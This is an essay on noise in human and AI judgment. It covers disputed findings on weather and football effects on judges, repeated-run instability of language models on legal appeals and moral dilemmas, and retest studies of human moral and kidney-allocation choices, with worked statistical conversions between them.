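Spamann (2022), in *Comment on “Temperature and Decisions”*, traced most of the effect to errors. The data set gave the immigration court in Arlington, Virginia, the weather of Arlington, Texas. It also calculated daytime averages using Greenwich time, lacked the cases from 2001, and counted the 27% of applications that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned as judges' rulings. Once Spamann corrected these errors, the drop shrank to 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In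 a larger sample covering 1990 to 2019, approvals rose by 0.3 points for each 10°F. He also found no effect of weather on the sentences federal judges passed between 1992 and 2003.

Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann*, accepted several corrections and still found an effect of about the original size. Their new analysis left out Chinese applicants, a quarter of the cases, because, they argued, a special rule about coercive population control made those cases different. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute as an outsider and sided with Spamann. If the rule had limited judges' discretion, they should have differed less from one another over Chinese applicants, but they differed just as much. Roodman concludes that the original finding came from some form of filtering,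 in which only striking results get published. In related research, higher temperatures were associated with harsher outcomes in Texas and India but made essentially no difference in New South Wales.

The football study has a stronger design. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) studied first-time offenders aged 10 to 17 in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012, whose cases a computer assigned to judges at random within each court. Judges gave longer sentences in the working week after Louisiana State University (LSU) lost a football game that it was likely to win according to Las Vegas betting odds. Unexpected wins and losses in games with close odds made no difference. The results of other well-known college teams also made no difference, nor did LSU's results the following week, which could not have influenced sentences already passed. The effect was stronger among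 judges with a bachelor's degree from LSU.

According to the ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds*, an earlier version of the research put the increase at about 35 days on an average sentence of 513, and at 74 days for judges who had attended LSU. The researchers had about 8,200 sentences from 207 judges, according to Above the Law's *football is a matter of life and limb in the south* (2016), but only 14 upset losses, according to a commentary from the think tank FEE. Judges sentencing in the same week had all heard the same football news, so the evidence is closer to 14 observations than to 8,200, and anything else unusual about those weeks could be mistaken for an effect of football. The checks on other teams and later games make this less likely, but nobody seems to have reanalysed these data as Spamann did the asylum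 records.

If the football effect is real, it is a very small part of occasion noise. The fourteen affected weeks are about 1.6% of the period. If sentences were spread evenly over that period, adding 35 days to 1.6% of them would produce a standard deviation of only about 4 days across all sentences. Judges' other good and bad weeks might add far more, but researchers have no list of them.

### Why giving many judges the same file does not settle it

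Differences between judges are much easier to find. Spamann notes that after adjustment for applicants' nationality and other circumstances, the asylum grant rates of the middle half of immigration judges still span more than 20 percentage points. That is nearly twenty times the original estimate of the effect of a 10°F rise in temperature.

Those judges heard different applicants. A sentencing experiment avoids this problem by giving every judge the same written files, so any difference between two sentences for one file must come from the judges. But each judge reads each file only once, so the experiment can't separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise. Invented sentence lengths, in months, for two groups of judges illustrate the difficulty.

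| Group | Level noise | Stable pattern noise | Occasion noise | System noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady judges with strong reactions to certain cases | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Erratic judges with mild reactions to certain cases | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

An experiment in which each judge read many files once would find the level noise by comparing the judges' average sentences. It would combine the remaining noise, which has a variance of 40 in both groups (36 + 4 and 4 + 36), so it could not tell the groups apart. A second reading would distinguish them, since the gap between a judge's two sentences for one file would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 months in the first group and 8.5 in the second. But a second reading is hard to arrange, because a file describing a particular person's crime is easier to remember than a smudged fingerprint.

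### Five hundred split appeals

Writers who argue for using AI in the law often cite the "hungry judge" finding. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) objects that they use this doubtful finding to answer worries about biased software. Their argument also depends on the software being more consistent than the judge, and researchers can test the software's consistency directly.

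Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked models the same legal questions twenty times each, using 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals. Three judges normally hear such an appeal, and in all 500 cases one of them had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. It was told to give both sides equal strength and not to hint at the outcome. It also changed the names, since models have almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The questions averaged 665 words and asked which of two parties should win.

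Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put each question 20 times, at temperature zero, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading models then but are now several generations old. Each run started in a fresh context with a prompt to think step by step, and a follow-up request asked the model to name the winner. The researchers called a model unstable on a question if any of its 20 answers differed. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Because temperature zero removes random sampling, the variation presumably came from numerical noise in the hosted services.

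A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weighing of the arguments. One question about free speech in advertising turned on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models found that the restriction met this test in some runs and failed it in others. A lawyer who ran the question once therefore could not have told from the answer that the next run might favour the other side.

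The models were mostly unstable on different questions. Of the 500 questions, 24 were unstable for all three models, compared with about 11 or 12 expected if their instability had been independent. The correlations between one model's stability and another's ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. Every question had divided a panel of judges, but that difficulty explains little about which questions a particular model is unstable on. Numerical noise can change an answer only when the model is nearly tied between two answers, and those near-ties mostly occur on different questions for each model.

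Greater stability did not make a model more accurate. Claude 3.5 matched the court's majority in 52.9% of its answers and GPT-4o in 53.9%, although GPT-4o was unstable on four times as many questions. Gemini 1.5 matched it in 46.4%. The models agreed with one another far more often, in 70% to 79% of answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspect that condensing a case into five paragraphs may tilt it towards one side. If so, the models answered a different and slightly easier question than the judges did.

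Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. Its temperature was fixed at 1, so its runs included ordinary sampling noise, yet it was unstable on only 14 of the 50, or 28%. They estimated a 96% probability that o1 was more stable than GPT-4o, but could not test whether its longer reasoning explained the difference.

None of this shows that judges would have done better. The panels' split votes reflect differences between judges, so they don't show whether a dissenter would dissent again if given the same case.

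### Two answers or twenty

The instability figures also depend heavily on the number of runs. Suppose an answerer, human or machine, gives the dominant answer to a two-way question with probability p, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance of seeing at least one disagreement in n answers is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is the formula for repeat agreement, extended from two answers to n and subtracted from one. With p = 0.99 and two answers, this is 1 − 0.9801 − 0.0001, or about 2%. With twenty answers, 0.99 to the power 20 is 0.818 and the last term is negligible, which leaves about 18%. The same answerer thus looks unstable on 2% of questions or on 18%, depending only on how often somebody asks.

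| Probability of the dominant answer | Disagreement in 2 answers | In 5 answers | In 20 answers | In 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

Human studies almost always compare two answers to the same question, so the legal figures need converting before they can be compared with human retests. The 20-run percentage alone isn't enough to calculate how often two runs would disagree, because it doesn't measure how unsteady each unstable question was. It does limit the possible range. At one extreme, the model wavers slightly and equally on every question. At the other, it is perfectly steady on most questions and equally likely to give either answer on the rest.

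| Model in the experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Any disagreement in 20 runs | Two runs disagree, if all questions are equally unsteady | Two runs disagree, if the unstable questions are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 5.4% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 6.7% | 25.2% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a disproportionate number of questions on which only one or two of the twenty runs gave a different answer, so their true figures should be well below those in the right-hand column. The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose a person's answers match 90% of the time when she judges items twice, like those of the fingerprint examiners on mated prints. If she judged each item twenty times, she would change her answer at least once on about two thirds of them, assuming all the items were equally hard and she didn't remember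 her earlier answers. Real items vary in difficulty, so the true share would be lower, but it could easily exceed the 10% found by comparing two answers.

The two-run figure matters to a client whose lawyer asks a model once, because it gives the chance that a second run would have reversed the advice. Twenty runs are more useful for checking whether a question has a settled answer, and the split among them is more useful still. If the answers divide 14 to 6, two new runs would disagree about 42% of the time, whereas with a 19-to-1 split they would disagree about 10% of the time. In the headline percentage, these two questions each count as one unstable question.

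### Newer models, and the same question on another day

Nobody seems to have repeated the twenty-run legal experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026, so its percentages describe models that most lawyers no longer use. The nearest later work on legal questions is *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested whether models can judge ordinary meaning, or how an ordinary speaker would understand the words of a law. It again found the models unstable and urged caution. It cites critics who object that a model's answers are not always reproducible and, separately, that even a reproducible answer may not measure what ordinary people understand by the words. Running the model more often would not fix the second problem.

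Newer models can still be unstable at temperature zero. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports this in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on a non-legal task. The researchers gave the model reference material that covered only part of each question and checked how it handled the rest. In early trials at temperature zero, its answers agreed within a day but shifted between days. On one case it gave the same verdicts in 9 of 10 runs, and six days later it gave the opposite answer in all three runs.

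If each run independently had a 10% chance of giving the minority answer, three in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries. The true odds are less extreme, because the researchers presumably picked their most striking case and ten runs are too few to estimate a probability precisely. Still, it is more likely that something about the service changed during those six days, such as the hardware or software that handled the requests. The formula for n answers assumes a fixed p, but p seems to have changed here.

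The researchers responded by dropping temperature zero and sampling each case five times at the default setting. That represents the variation more accurately, but five runs on one day would still miss a change the following week. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme do not report how they spaced their twenty calls per question. If they made the calls within minutes of one another, the models may vary more from week to week than the 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% suggest.

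## Moral dilemmas judged again a week later

Psychologists can put the same invented moral dilemma to the same person twice by changing the characters' names, which a court can't do with a real case. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) did this with six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone could kill one person to save others. They recruited 461 people online, nearly all British, to rate each dilemma from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither", and to rate the same six again six to eight days later. Excluding everyone who missed the second round or failed an attention check left 288 people. Of these, 241 completed a third round after another six to eight days and passed its attention check.

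The researchers changed the names to make the stories harder to recognise, but a story about a mother who smothers her crying baby is hard to forget in a week, so some of the agreement between rounds may come from memory.

### How far the ratings moved

Between the first two rounds, participants changed 49% of their ratings on average. A reversal is a change that crosses the midpoint, from favouring the killing to opposing it, or vice versa.

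| Dilemma | What happens to the one person | Test-retest correlation | Ratings changed | Ratings reversed | Average size of a reversal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | A bystander's noise draws a shark to him | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 3.43 |
| Gas | A switch sends poison gas into his room | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 3.39 |
| Footbridge | A bystander pushes him in front of a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 3.40 |
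| Transplant | A surgeon kills him for his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 4.55 |
| Expedition | A fellow hostage cuts his throat so that the rest can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 3.22 |
| Baby | A mother smothers her baby so that soldiers won't find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 3.35 |
| Overall | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 3.56 |

Ratings that changed moved by an average of 1.93 points out of a possible six. The reversals were much larger, equivalent to moving from 2 to between 5 and 6. About another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Roughly a quarter of the judgments therefore ended in a different verdict (for, against or neither), and another quarter kept the same verdict but changed in strength.

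The Transplant dilemma had by far the fewest changed ratings but the second-lowest correlation, probably because most participants agreed that a surgeon shouldn't kill a healthy patient. Such agreement lowers the correlation, as it did for the like-minded judges in the sentencing example.

The reversals were spread too widely for a few erratic participants to explain them. Between the first two rounds, 46% of participants reversed none of their six ratings, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and about 5% reversed three or more. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse, the shares would have been about 41%, 39%, 16% and 4%. Participants also did not generally become surer of their judgments. Among the ratings that moved but stayed on the same side of the scale, 45% became more extreme, close to the 50% expected by chance.

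### Changing one's mind and wavering

Some of these changes may not be occasion noise, because a participant could have thought about the footbridge during the week and found a good reason to judge it differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this in participants' own accounts, their thinking styles and the third round of ratings.

In the third round, 46.5% of participants said they had thought about or discussed at least one dilemma outside the study, and 16.2% said they had changed their minds as a result. This smaller group made 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two rounds and 18.8% of the reversals, so its members changed their ratings about as often as everyone else.

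The thinking-style scales measured how willing participants were to consider evidence against their own views, how much they enjoyed hard thinking, and how well they solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. If reasons drove the changes, reflective people should have changed their ratings more. No score predicted whether a rating would change. People who enjoyed thinking reversed their judgments slightly more often and good puzzle-solvers slightly less often, but both effects were weak. The enjoyment scale was also unreliable here, because answers to its five questions correlated poorly.

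The third round is a better test, because a change made for a good reason should last. Ratings that had switched sides in the first interval had 4.94 times the odds of switching again in the second, compared with ratings that had stayed on the same side. Ratings that had changed by any amount had 3.11 times the odds of changing again, compared with those that had not changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

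The researchers report an odds ratio, which compares the ratings that changed with those that did not, but they do not report what share of the changes lasted. Reversals made up 14% of ratings in the first interval and 12% in the second. Combined with the odds ratio of 4.94, these figures imply that roughly 32% of the reversed ratings crossed back, while 9% of the others crossed for the first time. About two thirds of the reversals would then have lasted another week, or at least not crossed back. The true share may be somewhat different because the odds ratio comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for unsteady people and difficult dilemmas.

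Pure noise would make nearly as many changes appear to last, so the two-thirds figure is weak evidence of lasting change. Suppose a participant answers yes or no at random with some fixed probability, and her first two answers differ. Her third answer is equally likely to match either of them, whatever the probability is. Noise alone would therefore undo half of all reversals, or slightly fewer if she sometimes answers "Neither". If every change lasted, none would be undone. The estimate that about a third were undone is closer to the half expected from noise than to zero.

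In his master's thesis on the same participants, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) reports that the change in a rating over one interval predicted its change over the other with a slope of −0.39, which supports the same conclusion. The slope is easy to interpret if he counted increases as positive and decreases as negative, as seems likely. If each rating is a fixed value plus independent noise with variance v, the difference between two ratings has variance 2v. Successive changes share the middle rating with opposite signs, so their covariance is −v and the slope is −v/2v, or −0.5. If all changes were lasting, with no noise, the slope would be 0. A slope of −0.39 would therefore mean that about 78% of the variance in the changes was temporary and 22% lasted at least until the third round.

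Even a lasting change may not have come from a reason, since a participant may remember her last answer and repeat it. The ratings became steadier with practice. Among the 241 people who completed all three rounds, the correlation rose from 0.67 in the first interval to 0.74 in the second, and the share of changed ratings fell from 48% to 43%. Three answers are too few to show which participants were wavering. That would take something closer to the ten sessions of a later experiment on kidney patients.

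### Other retests of moral judgment

Helzer and colleagues (2017) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, a study of 122 adults. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, participants gave yes-or-no answers to five sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart, and the correlation between sessions was 0.66. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's later study also found 0.66, but calculated it differently. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of each dilemma separately and then averaged the six correlations.

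Someone who approves of three killings out of five in both sessions counts as perfectly consistent when their judgments are averaged, even if they are not the same three killings. Helzer and colleagues could therefore correctly report that people kept their relative standing on utilitarianism (here, the readiness to sacrifice one person for several) even though many individual judgments changed.

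Rehren's thesis also compares the dilemmas with two questionnaires in which people rate general moral statements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and includes the statement that it's wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven areas, such as family and property. Both are about right and wrong, unlike questionnaires on general personal values. Graham et al., Curry et al. and Hatemi et al. had retested people on one or both.

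| Questionnaire and researchers | People | Gap | Test-retest correlations, by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations, Graham and colleagues | 123 | 37 days | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Moral Foundations, Curry and colleagues | 137 | 30 days | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| Moral Foundations, Hatemi and colleagues | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Moral Foundations, Hatemi and colleagues | The same 127 | 1 year | 0.73 to 0.83 |
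| Morality-as-Cooperation, Curry and colleagues | 137 | 30 days | 0.66 to 0.87 |

The dilemmas, at 0.66, don't stand out from these, although their designers meant them to be hard. The length of the gap also seems to matter little. Over two and a half years, participants in the study by Hatemi and colleagues changed 44% to 51% of their ratings, depending on the area, and reversed 13% to 20%. Participants judging the dilemmas changed and reversed similar shares in a week. Most of the variation is apparently present from the start, as also seems true of the fingerprint examiners. However, the samples and questions differ, and people who stay in a panel for years may be unusually consistent.

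Moral judgments on subjects that people care about may be more stable than ratings of hypothetical dilemmas about sharks and runaway railway cars. Luttrell and Togans (2021) analysed five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics and found that attitudes were more stable when people considered them a matter of morality, though the effect varied by topic.

### Whether the survey or the judgment was unsteady

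A participant with a settled view of the footbridge dilemma might still click 5 one week and 6 the next, or misread the scale. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise this objection themselves. If such measurement error explains the changes, people's moral judgments could be much more stable than their ratings. Some critics also doubt that participants take such outlandish stories seriously.

They answer that the error would still be a problem for research that relies on such ratings. By a common convention in psychology, a test-retest correlation of 0.70 is adequate, and the margin of error around their 0.66 includes that value. But some researchers have used a single dilemma to measure how utilitarian a person is. With 14% of ratings reversing, about one participant in seven would get the opposite result a week later. But if the changes are real, they threaten a common method in moral philosophy,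 which tests general theories against judgments of particular cases, because two opposite judgments of the same act can't both be correct.

The sizes of the changes partly help to distinguish changed judgments from response errors. Imprecise use of the scale can explain a move from 5 to 6, but hardly a reversal of three or four points. Carelessness could explain some of those reversals, perhaps especially in Transplant, where the few reversals averaged 4.55 points out of a possible six. Each round had only one attention check, which some careless participants presumably passed by luck. The distinction matters less for a comparison with models, since a model's recorded answers also include any slips in reading the question or using the scale.

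### Models given an identical dilemma

Models can judge exactly the same text twice, including the names. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models from 2024 and 2025 judge 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers decide who behaved badly. Each model judged every original post three times at temperature 0.4, choosing among five verdicts such as "the narrator is at fault" or "no one is at fault". GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of the posts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 93.8%, Qwen2.5 72B on 90.2% and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%.

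As with the legal questions, these figures need to be converted to the rate at which two answers disagree. When three verdicts don't all match, usually two agree and one differs, so two of the three pairs disagree. Two runs would therefore disagree on about 2.6% of the posts for GPT-4.1 and 8.9% for DeepSeek V3. People changed their verdict on about a quarter of the dilemmas, but the posts were often easier to judge than the dilemmas. The models blamed the other party in 55.6% of their original verdicts, whereas in a sacrificial dilemma two serious obligations conflict.

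Ratings on a scale allow a closer comparison. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports on 19 model configurations that answered questions about healthcare cases on five-point and seven-point scales, ten times each with identical input. The median share of runs giving the most common answer was 63% on the least consistent question and 84% on the most consistent one. The chance that two runs match must lie between the square of that share and the share itself, which is 40% to 63% for the first question and 71% to 84% for the second. Participants in the dilemma study repeated their exact rating 51% of the time. On the least consistent question, then, typical models were not clearly more likely than people to repeat an exact rating, although responsibility for illness and a runaway railway car are very different subjects.

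### Models given a reworded dilemma

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds, so their participants never saw exactly the same text twice. The closest comparable figure for language models therefore includes context sensitivity. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made small edits to forum posts, such as changing the weather or deleting a sentence, and 7.5% of the model verdicts flipped. When they retold the conflict in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, 24.3% flipped.

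Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% flip rate as within the range of sampling noise, because three identical runs gave mixed verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts, depending on the model. But a flip is a disagreement between one new run and the majority of three earlier ones, which happens less often than a mixed verdict among three. If a model gives a minority verdict with a small probability q, three runs are mixed about 3q of the time, while a new run departs from the majority only about q of the time. If two verdicts are equally likely, the figures are 75% and 50%. The flip rate expected from noise alone is therefore between one third and two thirds of the mixed-verdict rate. For GPT-4.1 this is 1.3% to 2.6%, but small edits flipped 7.3% of its verdicts. Only DeepSeek V3's flip rate, 8.2%, falls within the range expected from noise, 4.5% to 8.9%. The other three models seem to have reacted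 to details that should not matter, although deleting a sentence may sometimes have removed something relevant.

Changing the instructions also had large effects. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour, changed 22.5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such choices affect verdicts more than anything else they tested. However, they measured this on a smaller sample with equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so a much larger share of its posts had nobody or everybody at fault. Rewording flipped those verdicts about half the time, compared with 8.9% when the other party was at fault. The choice of posts therefore explains part of the difference between the effects of small edits and changed instructions.

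Edits to a post were more likely to change a model's verdict if that verdict also varied between identical runs. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. When a model is evenly split between verdicts, a random draw or a new sentence about the weather can easily change the result.

Newer models have been fairly consistent when dilemmas are reworded, but the tests are small or indirect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) covers five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave the same yes-or-no verdict on nine or ten of ten reworded pairs. With ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), four models chose what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Rewording 262 prompts did not reliably change how often they put the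 living being first. Because this is an overall rate, reversals in opposite directions would cancel out, as in the court records.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of a model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, and 6.6% after training that rewarded the model's own moral arguments. The first figure is close to the 14% of human ratings that reversed, but it combines an order effect with any sampling noise. The training barely changed how often the model sided with whoever was telling the story. When it was given the same conflict from each side in turn, it did so in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after.

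Inconsistencies are much larger when the questions themselves differ. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs of answers compared. The researchers asked three small open models three differently framed questions about each scenario, to be answered from one ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism, and then translated the answers into logical statements. The contradiction rate measures how inconsistently a model applies one standpoint to related questions, not how much its answers vary between runs.

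### The human baselines in the model papers

Two of these papers on models also describe how people behave, but neither contains a retest. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) had 22 models judge dilemmas and then versions with a morally relevant change, such as making the victim a family member. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the moral rule. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people, whose answers shifted by 8 to 12 points. But each person saw only one version of each scenario, so the survey doesn't measure how consistent any individual was. For the models, they pooled 60 answers per scenario across three question formats, two option orders and ten repeats, so the pooled figure doesn't separate sampling noise from context sensitivity.

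Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, call the consistency of 13 models "near-robotic" and abnormal by human standards. They sorted the models' explanations into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. Every model scored above 0.90 on a measure of how similar its stages were across six different dilemmas. This measure compares answers to different questions, so it doesn't capture sampling noise. For the human comparison, Kasat and colleagues refer to "empirical studies" without naming one at that point. The human reference they do name is the Moral Machine survey (Awad and colleagues, 2018), which recorded which lives people would spare in a car crash but didn't sort their reasoning into stages or ask the same people again later. The nearest retests are of interviews and questionnaires built on Kohlberg's theory, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong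 list correlations for these from 0.44 to 0.72. Those are correlations across people, so they can't be compared with the models' scores either.

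## Who gets the kidney, judged by people over ten sessions and by models over sixty runs

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about each dilemma at most three times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same moral question up to twenty times over two weeks. Each question described two invented patients who needed a kidney transplant, and participants chose which one should receive the only available kidney. One patient goes without a kidney either way, so participants can't avoid the decision by doing nothing, as they can in a sacrificial dilemma.

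### The same patients in ten sessions

In the first of two studies, the patients differed in how many decades of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many serious crimes they had committed. The second study used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two working weeks. Most pairs were random and new, but the same six appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. To disguise the repeats, the researchers swapped the patients between left and right and listed their characteristics in a different order.

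The second study gives the clearest results because it had more people and harder choices. It recruited 82 participants and analyzed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. On three pairs where nearly everyone preferred the same patient, the average dominant share was between 99.0% and 99.6%. On three contested pairs, it was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%.

Individual participants differed widely around these averages. On each contested pair, between 15 and 23 participants chose the same patient every time, while three or four gave their most frequent answer less than 60% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six pairs.

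In the first study, which had only 19 people in the analysis, dominant shares on the three pairs meant to be contested were higher, at 95.3%, 93.9% and 89.7%. Only the last pair had divided participants as much as the researchers intended.

### What a coin tosser would score

A dominant share cannot fall below 50%, and someone with no preference usually scores higher than that. If a participant tosses a coin to choose between the same two patients in each of ten sessions, she will get a 5–5 split only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, one patient comes out ahead by luck, and the measure counts that patient as her dominant choice.

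| Split in ten tosses | Chance of this split | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 50% |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 60% |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 70% |
| 8–2 | 8.8% | 80% |
| 9–1 | 2.0% | 90% |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 100% |

If someone answered ten times by tossing a coin, their more frequent answer would make up 62.3% of the total on average. This dominant share would average 75% over two answers, 66% over six, 59% over twenty and 55% over sixty. A dominant share of 70% is therefore below the chance average for two answers but well above it for sixty.

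The floor distorts scores most for people who waver. Someone who chooses one patient 60% of the time in the long run will score about 65% on average over ten answers, only two points more than someone tossing a coin. If she chooses that patient 90% of the time, her average score is very close to 90%, because she will rarely pick the other patient more often in ten answers. The 86% to 88% on contested pairs is therefore only slightly inflated overall, but the few participants who scored below 60% may have had no preference.

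### Close calls

Boerstler and colleagues checked whether people changed their answers because they were careless. Participants were about equally steady whether they answered quickly or slowly, with an average dominant share of 93.1% over all the repeated pairs and 92.1% for answers that took at least nine seconds. On the contested pairs, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took longer, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1 on one pair. The second study also asked participants to confirm every choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time, so slips of the mouse explain little of the variation.

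Complicated comparisons did not seem to be the cause either. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed in all five characteristics, as in the contested pairs, and people still gave their dominant answer 99% of the time.

Close calls explained more. From each participant's choices, the researchers estimated how much weight she gave to each characteristic. Multiplying each weight by the difference between the two patients, then adding up the results, gives the gap in priority between them. On the contested pairs, people with a larger gap were steadier, with a correlation of 0.43. The method they used, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap into a probability:

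probability of choosing Patient A = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)).

This is the softmax formula for two options, with the gap in place of the difference between two tokens' scores. Suppose a participant gives a weight of 0.15 to each extra year of life and 0.30 to each extra year on the waiting list (both weights are invented). Patient A would gain ten more years of life than Patient B, who has waited four years longer. The gap is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so she chooses Patient A 57% of the time. If Patient A would gain 20 more years instead, the same weights give a gap of 1.8 and a probability of 86%.

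Some of this wavering may not be a fault in her judgment. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who considers two patients equally deserving can pick either one and still be judging consistently. They add that the patients would care about the outcome.

### Wavering and drift

A person's answers can also change because her weights change. Suppose that after a week the participant comes to give waiting time twice the weight, 0.60 instead of 0.30. The gap becomes 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9, and she chooses Patient A 29% of the time instead of 57%. This is preference drift, a lasting change in someone's decision rule. Occasion noise is the variation in her choices while her weights stay the same.

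The dominant share cannot distinguish switching once from switching repeatedly. Someone who chooses Patient A in the first five sessions and Patient B in the last five has a dominant share of 50%, and so does someone who alternates between them.

To look for drift, Boerstler and colleagues trained a small statistical model on each participant's choices in each session, then had it predict the participant's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average. For a simulated person who always followed the same strict list of priorities, the figure was 88.6%, because 60 choices are not enough to determine a rule exactly. The researchers took the nine-point difference as evidence that people change their rules between sessions. But real people with fixed rules also choose inconsistently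 when a decision is close, which makes their rules harder to recover from any one session, so some or all of the difference could be noise.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger experiment that offers a better test. They asked people to take part in five sessions, about two days apart, and repeated six pairs twice in every session. The patients now differed in up to eight characteristics. The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. If conscientious people were more likely to come back, those left out may have judged less consistently.

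On average, participants went against their dominant choice in 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient. Each participant saw a repeated pair six to ten times, so people choosing at random would have gone against their dominant choice about 36% of the time. On the least consistent pair, the average participant did so at more than half that rate. People wavered more when the two patients were close in priority, as in the earlier study, and when they took more characteristics into account.

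Keswani and colleagues then compared the rules they had estimated for each session. If a person has a fixed rule but applies it inconsistently, sessions a week apart should agree as well as sessions on consecutive days. If the rule drifts, agreement should fall as the gap lengthens. Agreement did fall, but its rank correlation with the gap was only −0.12. The calculation also pools all participants, so some of the decline could come from less consistent people taking longer breaks.

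The researchers divided participants at the median on two measures, the steadiness of their answers and the steadiness of their estimated rule.

| | Steadier rule | Less steady rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people whose answers varied while their rule stayed stable are the best candidates for occasion noise without drift. The 49 with steady answers and a shifting rule came to rely more on the characteristic that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have been working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone cannot show which. Variation in answers and instability in the rule had a correlation of 0.65, as one would expect if varying answers make a rule look unstable.

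The 153 people who were less steady on both measures changed the importance they gave to different characteristics much more than the others did. Keswani and colleagues report that this change grew over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74, but they measured it by adding up squared changes since the first session, and that total can only grow. Errors in estimating the rule also add to it, so a high total does not show that a person's values moved in any direction.

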